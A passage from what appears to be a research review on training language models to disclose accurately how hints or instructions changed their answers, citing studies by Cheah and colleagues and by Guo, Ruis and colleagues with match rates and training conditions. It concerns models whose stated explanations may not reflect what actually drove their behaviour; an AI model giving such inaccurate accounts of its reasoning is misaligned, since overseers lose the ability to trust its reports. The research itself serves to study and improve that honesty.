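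Training worked better when it rewarded explanations that mentioned a word only if it had mattered, with correlations of 0.54 and 0.40. However, before training began, Cheah and colleagues had already worked out which words mattered. They didn't measure how much the models' decisions changed afterwards, so some of the improvement may not come from better disclosure.

Outdated labels may do less harm than this suggests. In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) trained models to state how their answer would change without a given hint or instruction. The training labels described only the original model's behaviour, and training then changed some of that behaviour. Where the old and new behaviour called for different explanations, the trained model's explanation matched the new behaviour 63% to 82% of the time, depending on the task.

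This happened only when the researchers also penalised the model for drifting too far from its original answers. In another experiment, they varied how often the training explanations matched the model's current behaviour. The effect appeared when at least 70% matched, but not at 60%. Most of these experiments used Qwen3-8B, and each model learned a single task.

All three methods teach a model to report the effect of a change that someone else has chosen. A model trained this way might correctly report that clearing Ana's debts would not have been enough. To identify 42 as the lowest sufficient income, it would need to get the answer right for both 41 and 42.
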